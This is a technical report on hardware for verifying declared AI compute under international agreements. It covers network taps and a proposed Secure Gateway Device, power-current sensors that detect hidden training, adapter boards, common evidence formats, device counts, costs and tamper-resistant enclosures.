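Gaudi 3's Ethernet ports are on the same chip as the accelerator, so a card can't be inserted between them. But Ethernet is a public standard, so a tap on the cables leaving the server could decode the packets. A tap could do the same on the Ethernet links between Huawei's supernodes. Replacing the Qingtian card in each CloudMatrix384 node wouldn't give access to that traffic, because the accelerators don't use the card to reach other supernodes.

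### A standard slot in the wrong place

The slot for OCP NIC 3.0, the Open Compute Project's standard format for network cards, would suit a verification module well. NVIDIA sells the ConnectX-8 in this format, with a 16-lane edge connector that supports PCIe 6.0, 5.0 and 4.0. A few pins on the card signal whether it needs one 16-lane link, two 8-lane links or four 4-lane links. At least one older Huawei training server also accepts a network card in an OCP format, though not necessarily version 3.0. A module in this format could realistically be compatible with many servers mechanically, electrically and at the protocol level.

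However, such a slot normally connects to the host, and the newest accelerators don't send their traffic through the host, partly because that would be too slow. Sixteen lanes of PCIe 5.0 carry about 63 gigabytes a second in each direction, but the B300's 800-gigabit-per-second network connection needs 100, so a card behind a PCIe 5.0 processor would be a bottleneck. NVIDIA instead connects the network chip directly to the GPU over PCIe 6.0, which is twice as fast. The short path on one board also reduces signal loss.

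Another reason to put the network chips on the baseboard is that an eight-GPU server with one chip per GPU would otherwise need eight such slots and space for eight cards. NVIDIA also avoids separate PCIe switches this way, according to its description of the ConnectX-8.

A module in a host's OCP slot could still observe incoming training data, user requests and perhaps finished models leaving. But the prover could route any of these through the accelerators' own network instead, so the verifier would also need evidence from that network or some way to confirm that it doesn't connect to the outside.

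### Taps on optical links

A fibre tap can use a passive splitter with any accelerator at the end of the link. The splitter is a small glass component that divides the light between two fibres, one continuing to the original destination and the other leading to the verifier's equipment. The splitter needs no power, firmware or slot. An optical isolator can stop light from travelling back into the prover's network.

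The receiver behind the splitter has to match the link's speed and encoding, and its decoder has to support the link's protocol (Ethernet, InfiniBand or UnifiedBus). But the verifier can put the receiver and decoder in a separate box of any shape.

Some of the most valuable traffic, such as the NVLink signals in an NVL72, never reaches a fibre. Baker and colleagues find that tapping all communication between accelerators would require redesigned hardware beside the chips. They expect taps further from the chips to serve more as a supplement to re-running parts of the declared work than as a guarantee on their own.

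In the proposed scheme, a verifier might first re-run some of the captured kernels on secured chips to check that the accelerator's instructions do what the manufacturer claims. It would then either work out what traffic the declared code should produce and compare that with the samples, or try to reconstruct the code from the traffic. Both methods still need research.

Putting optics in the same package as the switch chip would remove one convenient attachment point for a verification device. Most switches have sockets for small plug-in modules that convert electrical signals to light. The device could be built as one of these modules and copy the data before conversion. With packaged optics, the electrical signal stays beside the switch chip, so outsiders can easily reach only the fibre. Huawei's Ascend 960 supernode already makes part of this change by moving the optics onto the board.

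Passive splitters could still work on those fibres, but the link would need spare optical power, because an even split leaves each branch with at most half. A designer who controls both ends may not have left that margin. Splitters also copy whatever is in the fibre, including signals the receiver isn't built to detect. Cankaya and colleagues describe a link that officially carries data only in the light's brightness, while the prover hides more data in its phase or polarisation. A device that receives each packet and sends out a new one would remove the hidden signal.

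### The Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues use this approach in their Secure Gateway Device. It sits on the links between the data centre and the outside world and handles all traffic in both directions, so the accelerators' form factor makes no difference. They prefer to place it where a separate gateway has already decrypted the incoming traffic.

The device works on outgoing packets as follows:

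1. **Random numbers.** The prover and the verifier each supply a number generator. Both commit to their values before revealing them, and the device combines the two. Neither side can choose the result.
2. **Cleaning.** The device replaces fields in which the prover could hide a message, such as port numbers and initial sequence numbers, with these random values. It sets padding to zero and keeps tables so that replies still reach the right place.
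3. **Re-timing.** It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets can also carry a message.
4. **Hashing.** It computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the contents of each group of packets. Changing the contents would change the hash, but the verifier can't work backwards from the hash to the contents.
5. **Reporting.** Only the hashes go to the verifier, over a separate fibre. A passive splitter gives the prover a copy, so it can check that nothing else is leaving.
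6. **Challenge.** The prover keeps the original data. Later, the verifier picks a hash at random, and the prover sends the matching records to a secure facility. The facility repeats the computation and checks that the output produces the same hash.

Splitters inside the device let each side check the other's processors, so neither government has to trust a chip from the other. For example, a processor that the verifier supplied computes the hashes, and the prover can recompute them from its own copy of the data. The prover's equipment then controls the timing of the hashes, and the verifier uses another splitter to check that this equipment hasn't altered them.

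The number of challenges doesn't depend on the amount of traffic. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random challenges include at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 0.1% false records and 3,200 challenges, the chance is 96%. If only one record in 100,000 were false, the same 3,200 challenges would have a 3% chance of including one.

The traffic at this point is light. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 Hopper GPUs serving a language model to customers would send out about 40 gigabytes a second, even with very wasteful formatting. That is less than half of what a single B300's network connection can carry in each direction. They calculate that a reprogrammable chip costing about $4,000 could compute the hashes with roughly 13% of its circuits. The prover would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year, which would require about €22.5 million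 worth of hard drives. Better formatting could cut this by several orders of magnitude.

Hashing the traffic in very small pieces would compromise privacy. If each hash covered a single word fragment from a model's answer, the verifier could hash every possible fragment and look up the matches. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten fragments in each message, or computing one hash for a larger group of packets.

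### What the gateway would miss

The gateway does not observe anything that stays inside the data centre. The prover could train a forbidden model there, and the device would interfere only when somebody tried to send out the model or its results. That may be enough for many purposes, since an AI company usually wants to use what it trains. It is less reassuring against a state whose secret workload needs to return only a short answer, such as the location of a target or a few lines of code. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want other checks on how the accelerators are used, including taps on the internal network, which they leave to later work.

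Some information could also leak through the gateway itself. Language models don't always give the same output when they repeat a computation, so the facility has to tolerate small differences, and the prover can hide data in them. At an estimated 0.1 bits per word fragment, 200,000 GPUs running at full speed could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Fully repeatable computation would prevent most of this leakage, and some developers have published software for it. Faked hardware failures could carry roughly another kilobit a day. The design does not limit hidden messages coming in.

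All of this assumes that the tapped links are the only way for data to get out. Inspectors would have to look for undeclared cables and radio transmitters, and perhaps for signals sent through the power lines. Somebody could also physically remove a storage drive.

The Secure Gateway Device is still a design. Engineers have built and tested most of its components separately, including equipment that cleans traffic at 100 gigabits a second, but Cankaya and colleagues have not tested the complete system. Their software simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 8,000 times too slow for the cluster in their estimate. They expect a demonstration with one AI server to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months, and want security specialists to try to break it.

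## Power supply lines

Every accelerator draws more current when it works harder, whatever its socket or link protocol. Supply current is therefore the closest thing to a signal that all accelerators share. A sensor clamped around a cable can measure it without touching the metal, and the sensor can belong to the verifier, whereas a BMC's power readings come from the prover's own hardware. However, supply current carries much less information than the data path, and the wiring that delivers it differs between platforms.

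### What a current sensor can infer

A verifier would like to know how much computing an accelerator did and what kind of work it was. Power is a poor guide to the amount. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from this relation:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

A meter measures only the total on the left. On an NVIDIA A100 in SXM form, the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 picojoules for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit arithmetic on the numbers that take the most energy. Even if the verifier can confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range is still 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, so the same energy could power about twice as many operations.

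Hidden work has to fit into the energy and the time that the declared work leaves over. Let *h* be the declared work as a fraction of the most the accelerator could do in the period. With the A100 measurements, the hidden work, in the same unit, can't exceed the smaller of these two values:

- energy limit: 2.14*h* + 0.26
- time limit: 2 × (1 − *h*)

The 2.14 is the uncertainty in the energy a declared operation uses (1.09 picojoules) divided by the least energy a hidden operation could use (0.51 picojoules). The 0.26 comes from a 41-watt uncertainty in the overhead power, and the 2 comes from an A100 doing 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. Both limits equal 1.16 when *h* is 0.42. In this worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the accelerator could do at full speed in the declared format.

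Kimpson and colleagues ran a schedule that hid 0.41 and still passed the energy check, although perhaps no real schedule can reach the limit itself. Re-running the declared work on trusted hardware would lower the limit to 0.34, but only if the verifier also knew the accelerator's clock speed, which no verifier can yet measure from outside. Their lowest figure, 0.059, requires further assumptions about the hidden work and the accelerator's overhead. A treaty that capped total operations therefore couldn't rely on power meters alone.

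Recognising the kind of work is more promising, because training and inference draw current in different patterns. Each training step ends by updating the model's weights, which inference doesn't do. During the update, the accelerator mostly waits for memory, so the current dips briefly. When many accelerators train together, they also alternate between computing and exchanging results, about once a second.

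### Where a sensor could go

Electricity usually reaches a rack at a few hundred volts. Power supply units convert it to about 50 volts DC, and in newer racks a thick copper bar called a busbar distributes it to the trays. Regulators beside the chip lower it to about 1 volt. At that voltage, a 1,000-watt accelerator draws roughly 1,000 amps through many contacts, so a practical sensor has to sit upstream of these regulators.

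| Position | What one sensor covers | How to fit it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable to a PCIe card | One accelerator | Open the server and clamp the cable | Misses current that enters through the slot |
| SXM or OAM module connector | One accelerator | Interposer or new baseboard | No cable to clamp, and little space |
| Baseboard or tray input | Usually four or eight accelerators, sometimes with CPUs | Clamp where there are cables, otherwise a new connector | The accelerators' signals add up |
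| Rack busbar | All or much of a rack | Large sensor around or on the bar | Very high current; small jobs are hard to distinguish |
| Power supply unit | Part of a server's or rack's load | On its input cable or inside the unit | Units share the load, so none matches a particular accelerator |

On an SXM server, the nearest equivalent to clamping a PCIe card's cable would be clamping the 54-volt cables that NVIDIA allows for the H100 baseboard. One set of clamps would cover eight GPUs and the NVLink switches without disturbing any module.

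Sensors further out are less precise because, as Baker and colleagues note, the verifier has to estimate and subtract the consumption of everything else behind the meter, such as CPUs, network chips and cooling. On a 100-kilowatt rack, a 1% error is a kilowatt, more than an H100 uses. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. They could check the meter's total against the cooling equipment and the heat the building gives off.

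Energy storage is another reason to place the meter close to the accelerators. A battery or bank of capacitors between the accelerators and the meter can charge and discharge in step with the training, so that the meter records a flat load. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* notes that an operator might install such storage for innocent reasons, since power swings from training cause trouble for the grid. The verifier could put the meter on the accelerators' side of the storage, or meter the storage itself. If the storage is inside the rack, a meter on the rack's feed is too far from the accelerators to record their actual load.

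Without such storage, the meter could be fairly simple. In the simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, a facility-wide meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. It needed at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. It still detected 87% of runs within a day against the most effective disguise tested, which increased the computing needed for training by 93%.

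Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic about power as evidence, but they consider how to find an undeclared data centre from its electricity use. They write that a cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has no distinguishing power signature from outside. A verifier with a fast meter inside a declared data centre has an easier task, because it can compare the readings with a declaration.

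### A probe on one card

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports what is probably the closest test so far of a verification device on a supply line. The test used one NVIDIA H200 NVL, the PCIe card version of the H200. The probe was a Rogowski coil clamped around the card's power cable, a loop that senses changes in the magnetic field around the cable. It recorded 23.4 hours of current over 62 runs, at about 200,000 readings a second.

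The test follows a suggestion by Scher and Thiergart that inspectors record the chips' activity during permitted work, while they have temporary access to the code, and later flag activity that doesn't match. The permitted work here was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Kimpson's software divided the recordings into five-second windows and scored how much each differed from the permitted work. A separate set of recordings determined the score at which a window was flagged. Neither set included recordings of training.

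The software flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden in declared inference. The episodes lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, and the median detection delay was 3.0 seconds, not counting 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on.

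The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for all but 29 minutes of that time. The monitor raised none during those 29 minutes, though such a short test can't exclude a rate of about six alarms an hour. Even one false alarm per 8.8 hours would add up to more than 11,000 an hour across 100,000 accelerators. Inspectors could not investigate each one, so the system would need a way to sort them.

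An alarm also shows only that the GPU did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of the time that the GPU ran undeclared non-AI work. Such alarms would be acceptable if a treaty required the prover to declare all work, but a busy data centre would then have a lot to declare.

The model in Kimpson's test had only 168 million parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up about a third of a gigabyte of the card's 141 gigabytes of memory. A frontier model is far larger and needs many accelerators, which spend part of their time waiting for one another. The test did not include that waiting, or an opponent who adapted to the detector.

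### When the reference recordings are wrong

The monitor depends completely on the recordings of permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the prover's hardware. Kimpson changed them in several ways:

| Reference recordings | Detection of prohibited training | Alarms on declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes | One in 8.8 hours |
| Text generation only | Still flagged | On for 99.97% of idle time |
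| Text generation only, but with idle time in the threshold recordings | None of the 188 episodes | None |
| Training added to 5% of the threshold recordings | 0% for the hardest disguised run | Fewer than with clean recordings |
| Training in 7% of the main recordings | 0% for one type of undisguised training | Fewer than with clean recordings |

Inspectors would soon notice an alarm that never stopped during idle time. The last three failures are more dangerous because the monitor appears to be working. The 5% in the table was 90 seconds of training added to 28 minutes of recordings.

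Inspectors could test the monitor by running some known training and checking that it raises an alarm. This would expose the failure in the third row, where the monitor flagged only 0.17% of undisguised training. The test would miss the failure in the fourth row, where the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training but not the run that most resembled permitted work. Kimpson therefore recommends test samples that are as close as possible to the permitted work.

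Kimpson also advises inspectors to witness the recordings and spread them over several days. When the reference recordings came from a few minutes of a single run, 29% of ordinary text generation on other days was flagged. Witnessing the recordings may not be enough, because Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may find it hard to be sure they are seeing the code that is really running. Even with a trustworthy sensor, the verifier must therefore also trust the recordings.

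### Outside probes and built-in telemetry

Two other 2026 studies trained software on labelled examples of AI training and other workloads. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp used the same type of card, a similar probe and 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari used the GPU's own counters, which can be forged, instead of an outside sensor.

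| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari |
|---|---|---|
| Source of readings | Probe on the power cable | The GPU's own counters |
| Hardware | One H200 NVL | Nine types of NVIDIA GPU, up to eight in a server |
| Signals | Supply current | Nine, including power, temperature and memory use |
| Readings per second | 10 million | 1 |
| Overall accuracy | 97% | 98.2% |
| Detection under evasion strategies new to the software | 99–100% for three strategies; 48–88% for a fourth, or 98–100% with an extra test | 92.2% on average; 43% in the hardest case |

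The four strategies that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. Their detection rates are not directly comparable with Rahman and Tajdari's because the two studies tested different sets of strategies.

Rahman and Tajdari provide the better evidence that training looks similar on different hardware. When they trained the software on eight types of GPU and tested it on the ninth, its accuracy was always above 99%. But all nine types came from NVIDIA, and the software used several signals besides power. They also compared the reported power with independent readings from a smart plug for 49 workloads, but only on a desktop computer.

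Software trained on current alone may not transfer as well. Kimpson tried a published version of Gargiulo and Kulp's software on the new recordings, which came from the same type of card. One version labelled all the permitted prompt-reading as training. Another made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but missed one of the disguised training runs entirely. The two experiments used different workloads and recording settings, and the differences under a treaty would be much larger.

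Gargiulo and Kulp's results also suggest that the sensor doesn't need to be especially fast. Most of the useful signal was below 20 kilohertz, and cutting the data to about 39,000 readings a second hardly affected accuracy.

### Would it work on a module or a whole server?

Unlike the H200 NVL, SXM and OAM modules have no power cable to clamp. No published study appears to have used an outside sensor to look for hidden work on an SXM, OAM or Ascend accelerator. Nor does anyone seem to have tested one sensor on several AI accelerators for this purpose. The closest measurements come from other sources:

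- For SXM, Kimpson and colleagues used the A100's own energy counter, and Rahman and Tajdari used built-in counters on several modules. Rahman and Tajdari also cite measurements by Latif and colleagues of training on servers with eight H100s, but these were not a test against a dishonest operator.
- For AMD, *Minos* (2026) describes readings from servers with eight MI300X accelerators every 1 to 2 milliseconds, through AMD's own software interface.
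- *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) compares on-chip readings with separate sensors in two AMD-based supercomputers, Frontier and Portage. The separate sensors report the power of each of a server's four accelerators.
- For one sensor on many machines, Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, monitored a rack of 36 servers at its power distribution unit. The servers had only CPUs, and nobody was trying to hide anything.

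The sensors in Frontier and Portage belong to the machine's owner, so a verifier could not simply trust them. But they show that a server maker can measure each accelerator separately even when there is no power cable to clamp a sensor around. The maker could add the same kind of circuit to new boards and send its signal to a verifier's device.

If the 72 accelerators in a rack share one sensor and all train together, their power draw rises and falls in step, so the combined signal is 72 times as strong as one accelerator's. Unrelated fluctuations partly cancel and grow only about 8.5-fold, the square root of 72. A large training run should therefore stand out more clearly at the rack than at a single card, but a job on one accelerator would be easier to miss among the other 71.

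Kimpson's method would also need many more reference recordings. With three permitted activities, one accelerator has three possible states. Eight accelerators behind one sensor have 45 combinations of states and 72 have 2,701, even if it doesn't matter which accelerator is doing what. Software might learn to predict the combinations from fewer recordings, but somebody would have to show that it wouldn't miss hidden work.

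Converters and capacitors between the sensor and the accelerator may also smooth away the fast changes that the single-card tests relied on. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* plans a multi-GPU test with an outside meter, but the project does not yet have the equipment.

### From 12 to 800 volts

The platforms use a wide range of supply voltages. Dividing power by voltage gives the approximate current that a sensor would have to handle:

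| Supply line | Voltage | Current at full power |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA SXM2 module, 300 W | 12 V DC | 25 A |
| PCIe card, 600 W | 12 V DC | 50 A, some of it through the slot |
| AMD MI350X module, 1,000 W | 48 V DC nominal | 21 A |
| NVIDIA Rubin GPU, 2,300 W | 50 V DC at the board | 46 A |
| NVIDIA H100 baseboard, 6,860 W | 54 V DC | 127 A |
| Eight AMD MI355X modules, 11,200 W | 54 V DC | 207 A |
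| Huawei Atlas 950 cabinet, 100 kW | 380 V AC, or 240 or 336 V DC | 417 A at 240 V, over two feeds |

Huawei has not published the voltage at its Ascend training modules, so only the cabinet's feeds can be compared.

Delivering 100 kilowatts takes about 1,850 amps at 54 volts but only 125 amps at the 800 volts of NVIDIA's planned Kyber racks. In the same conductor, the lower current would cut the energy lost as heat by a factor of about 220. A verifier could also use a smaller current sensor, but it would need much better insulation and installers trained to work with high voltage. The voltage still has to be reduced before it reaches the chip, so another converter would sit between a sensor on the 800-volt line and the accelerators.

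A magnetic sensor can measure current at any of these voltages if its insulation is good enough. However, the Rogowski coil that Kimpson used doesn't respond to steady current or to changes slower than about 34 Hz, so it can't measure total energy. On a DC busbar, it also couldn't directly track the once-a-second variation in current during a large training run. A single type of sensor for all these servers would have to be something else, such as a Hall-effect sensor, which can measure the magnetic field of a steady current.

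The sensor would have to tolerate 12 to 800 volts, both AC and DC, and currents from about 20 to nearly 2,000 amps to work at every position. It should take about 40,000 readings a second near an accelerator, but two a second might be enough at the rack. The current range is probably the hardest requirement to meet. A clamp that fits a card's cable won't close around a busbar, and a sensor built for 2,000 amps would not easily detect small changes in a 20-amp current.

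## One module, one core with adapters, or one protocol

Since even a current sensor would need several versions, designers of a verification system have to decide what to keep the same across platforms. They could require one identical module. They could vet one core (the processor that checks and signs the evidence) and mount it on a different carrier board for each platform. They could let the hardware differ and standardise only the evidence it produces. Or they could work outside the servers, at the edge of the rack or cluster.

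| Strategy | What a new accelerator generation changes | What both states must inspect | What evidence is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One identical module | Nothing if the connector survives, otherwise everything | One design, and samples from its production line | Anything that doesn't reach a connector all platforms share |
| One core, different carrier boards | The carrier board, and the core if it can't keep up with the traffic | The core, plus every carrier board and its configuration | Little if the board reaches the data path, more if it doesn't |
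| Different hardware, one evidence format | Possibly the whole device, but rarely the format | Every device and the software that converts its readings | Measurements that only some platforms can supply |
| Rack or cluster edge | Receivers for faster links, sensors for new voltages | Fewer devices, but also the building and its cables | Whatever stays inside the rack or cluster |

### One identical module

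Baker and colleagues want both parties to use the same simple design so that each can check it thoroughly. Using one design limits access to the accelerator's data, because the connectors that nearly all servers share, such as the Ethernet management port, are far from that data.

A flaw in a single design would also be in every module built from it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft describing a system that engineers could add to existing hardware, points out that a state could practise its attacks in secret on copies of the equipment. An attack that worked on a copy would probably work in every data centre under the agreement.

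Using more than one kind of processor inside the module might help. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a device with two security processors built to the same specification, one from each bloc of countries. Everything passes through both processors, and the device locks if their outputs differ. Neither side has to trust the other's chip, but both have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie think the project could still be viable if overhead rose from, say, 5% to 10%.

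The two sides could instead adapt an existing design, such as the open-source security chip OpenTitan, or develop a new one together. Aarne and Petrie expect joint development to make hidden weaknesses harder to introduce, because each side would have to justify every choice to the other. But both sides would still need to know that the factory had built what they designed. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining several techniques, because no single one is sufficient, and applying the most demanding checks to the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. Neutral third parties could help where manufacturers won't open their factories to a rival state.

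The working draft is more pessimistic and recommends giving much lower priority to complex chips that both rivals trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried to build mutually trusted chips for three decades and have succeeded only with extremely simple ones. Instead, each state would trust its own processor and check the other's through optical splitters, as in the Secure Gateway Device. If the draft is right, every attachment point needs at least two cores, whatever board they sit on.

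### Adapters carry the signals

A vetted core on interchangeable carrier boards seems like the obvious compromise because the two states would examine the difficult part once, and a new accelerator would need only a new board. Covering every socket since 2016 would take at least seven boards, five for NVIDIA and two for OAM, plus an eighth for Ascend if its modules don't fit an OAM socket.

Adapters let one core fit different servers, but they add a part that both states must trust, because all the core's data about the accelerator passes through the carrier board. A dishonest prover could alter the board to drop some of the traffic or replace it with a recording of permitted work, and the core would sign the false evidence without detecting the change. A dishonest verifier could hide a chip on the board that copies model weights.

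How hard that is depends on what the board contains. If it has only connectors and copper, inspectors can X-ray it and test each connection against the drawing. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* makes a similar distinction, treating simple analog parts as inspectable but any chip that processes information as untrusted unless the state relying on the chip also made it. A board for slow management signals could use only inspectable parts. A board that monitored NVLink probably couldn't, because it would need a receiver to turn the waveform into bits, and perhaps a repeater to restore the signal. Part of an adapter can also be a file, as with Antmicro's remapping of signals, and inspectors would have to check that too.

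Signing the data before it reaches the adapter would prevent forgery, but the accelerator would have to do the signing, so the verifier would again have to trust the other side's chip. A sealed enclosure around the board would protect it after installation but wouldn't reveal a flaw that somebody had built in earlier.

The states could divide the manufacturing so that each has a reason to do it well. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could make the secure enclosures for the other's accelerators. They don't recommend this for the guarantee processor, since its maker could build in a way to restrict the other side's chips. An active carrier board raises the same worry, while a passive one seems closer to the enclosure.

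Inspection work also grows with the number of designs. If 1% of one design's boards are bad, inspectors have to examine about 300 random samples for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad board. A prover could tamper with just one design, so inspectors would need about 300 samples of each, or about 2,400 for eight designs.

### One format for the evidence

If the states agreed only on an evidence format, each manufacturer could use whatever hardware suited its machines. *Governing the Hardware Substrate* proposes something like this, with standardised telemetry and a root of trust that manufacturers build into the chips. Shared management messages already cover temperature, power and firmware versions. But a format only specifies how to record a reading, so both states would still have to inspect each kind of device that takes one.

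Hashes of network traffic might be a better common format than telemetry, because they hardly depend on the accelerator. The working draft uses them much as the Secure Gateway Device does, and the prover also lists which hashes belong to which files or answers. If the rules change, the secure facility that checks the data needs new software, but the taps can stay as they are.

The differences between platforms come back when the verifier checks the data. Accelerators add numbers in different orders and round the results differently, so the same model can produce slightly different outputs on two chips. To repeat a computation exactly, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* requires a record of:

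- the type of accelerator
- the exact model weights
- how the prover divided the work among accelerators
- the software versions
- how many requests the accelerators processed together at each step

The facility could then imitate the original order of additions on different hardware. The draft reports a working but slow emulator for a 4-billion-parameter model. Completely emulating an AI chip would be much more expensive. One expert told Baker and colleagues that it costs about 10,000 times as much as running the chip, so it would be practical only for very small samples. Baker and colleagues also suggest that the prover could convert its code to run on the verifier's hardware.

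Each new accelerator would therefore still require some platform-specific work, but in a few checking facilities instead of thousands of servers.

### Devices at the rack or cluster edge

Devices outside the servers avoid most of the redesign. For inference, the working draft suggests a boundary around each pod of a few hundred accelerators. Taps on that boundary would capture requests, answers and the files loaded into the pod, but not the fastest traffic, which would stay inside.

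Training is harder to monitor this way. The boundary may have to surround every accelerator in the training run. Otherwise, taps have to sample the links that accelerators use to combine their results and save copies of the model, and those links carry far more data.

Inspectors would have fewer boards to examine but more of the building. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says taps work only if they intercept all or almost all communication with the accelerators. It therefore calls for continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the tap cables, the people who enter and the equipment they touch. Sensors would also be used to detect suspicious radio signals or sound from the servers.

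An edge device might learn something about the inside by asking servers for random pieces of the data they claim to hold in memory. A slow answer would suggest the data was somewhere else. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, one probe per server would be an expensive way to do this, and nobody seems to have shown that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

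### Counting devices for 100,000 accelerators

This example uses the group sizes of NVIDIA's HGX servers and NVL72 racks. The worldwide column uses Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

| Placement | Devices for 100,000 accelerators | Devices for 20.2 million | Price limit per device |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per accelerator | 100,000 | 20.2 million | $300 |
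| One per eight-accelerator server | 12,500 | 2.5 million | $2,400 |
| One per 72-accelerator rack | 1,389 | 281,000 | $21,600 |

The price limits are based on the working draft's ideal that verification should add less than 1% to the cost of the hardware, and on Baker and colleagues' price of $30,000 for an H100. The draft's outer limit of 10% would allow prices ten times as high.

Baker and colleagues estimated that verification with small error bars might require millions of devices, one for each data-centre accelerator. The table's figures support this estimate, since even one device per server would take 2.5 million. Only rack-level devices bring the total below a million. Huawei systems would need more of these for the same number of accelerators, because a CloudMatrix384 computing rack holds 32 accelerators, so 100,000 accelerators would fill 3,125 racks. If each attachment point needs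 two cores, the number of cores is double the table's figure.

A $300 device could plausibly be a current sensor with a small processor, but not a chip that follows NVLink traffic. Even the $4,000 chip that Cankaya and colleagues chose for hashing would exceed the 1% limit for a server, but it would fit easily within the limit for a rack.

The savings are smaller for devices that monitor data. A B300 exchanges up to 2 terabytes a second over NVLink and the network together, of which 200 gigabytes is network traffic. At the same network speed per accelerator, a device that monitored everything leaving a 72-accelerator rack would have to handle 14.4 terabytes a second, so it would probably be a box with many receivers. Using one device per rack instead of one per accelerator would cut the number of devices by a factor of 72, but the total traffic they had to process by only a factor of ten.

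Power meters lose precision when they measure a whole server or rack instead of a single accelerator. An undeclared job on one accelerator makes up all the power measured by that accelerator's own sensor, but only about an eighth of the accelerator power measured at the server and about 1.4% of that measured at the rack. Each percentage point of computing that the verifier can't account for could hide the work of 1,000 accelerators in this cluster, or 202,000 worldwide.

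Suppose, as an illustration, that moving the sensors from the accelerators to the racks raised the unexplained share from 5% to 10%. The verifier would need 98,611 fewer sensors, which would save $29.6 million at $300 each, before the cost of the larger rack sensors. The prover could hide the work of another 5,000 accelerators, which cost $150 million. This suggests that using fewer sensors could save less than the value of the extra accelerators whose work could be hidden.

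Using fewer devices wouldn't reduce the number of inspections much either. To hide the activity of 1,000 accelerators, a prover would have to tamper with 1,000 accelerator devices, 125 server devices or 14 rack devices. For a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered device, inspectors would have to examine 298, 295 or 267 devices respectively. The 267 rack devices are almost a fifth of all rack devices. If the inspection destroyed them, replacing them at the 1% price limit would cost $5.8 million, compared with about $89,000 for the 298 accelerator devices.

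### The shape of the enclosure

A secure enclosure has to fit around the manufacturer's board, module or rack and let the heat out. Petrie and Aarne discuss boundaries of every size from a single chip to an entire data centre. The failure figures below assume one unexpected failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, which Cankaya and colleagues estimated from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s.

| Boundary | Accelerators exposed by one breach | Cooling | Expected failures in four years |
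|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | 1 | A thin barrier between chip and cold plate | 0.7 |
| Module | 1 | Heat sink or cold plate inside the enclosure, or a thin barrier beneath it | 0.7 |
| Tray or server | 4 or 8 | Air or liquid passes through the wall | 2.8 or 5.6 |
| Rack | 72 | Liquid passes through the wall, or a heat exchanger transfers the heat | 50 |

A barrier around the chip itself would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. A factory could add it early in the supply chain, and an attacker would probably need equipment such as a focused ion beam to change the circuits inside. However, all the accelerator's links would leave the protected area, so the device would ideally encrypt them.

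There is little room for a wall around each module. The OAM reference design leaves about a millimetre between adjacent modules. In the Vera Rubin tray, one cold plate covers two GPUs and a CPU, so the smallest practical enclosure would probably contain the whole board.

Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to develop because they don't have to fit closely around particular accelerators. NVIDIA's MGX rack standard already fixes the outer dimensions of a tray. Air-cooled servers need openings, which designers could fill with metal foam that blocks any straight path for a tool. Radio sensors could detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through the enclosure wall, or a sealed loop inside could transfer its heat to a second loop outside.

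The main weakness of a sealed rack is that it is hard to repair. Some failures need only a restart, but with 50 failures in four years, technicians would almost certainly have to open the rack. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that a sealed group can keep working after a few fail. This would be easier in an NVL72, where every GPU connects to central switches, than in Google's grid of accelerators, where one failure complicates the routes around it.

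In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, the same estimate gives 48 failures a day. If every failure required a repair, technicians would gain access to 48 accelerators a day when each module has its own enclosure, and up to 3,456 when each rack does. A treaty that relied on rack enclosures would need someone to witness the repairs and reseal the racks.

Strong enclosures exist, but mostly for devices that are much smaller and run much cooler. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware, and no public record of anyone breaking them. They still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. If each undetected breach cost $1 million, gaining access to 1,000 accelerators would cost $1 billion with one enclosure per accelerator but $14 million with one per rack.

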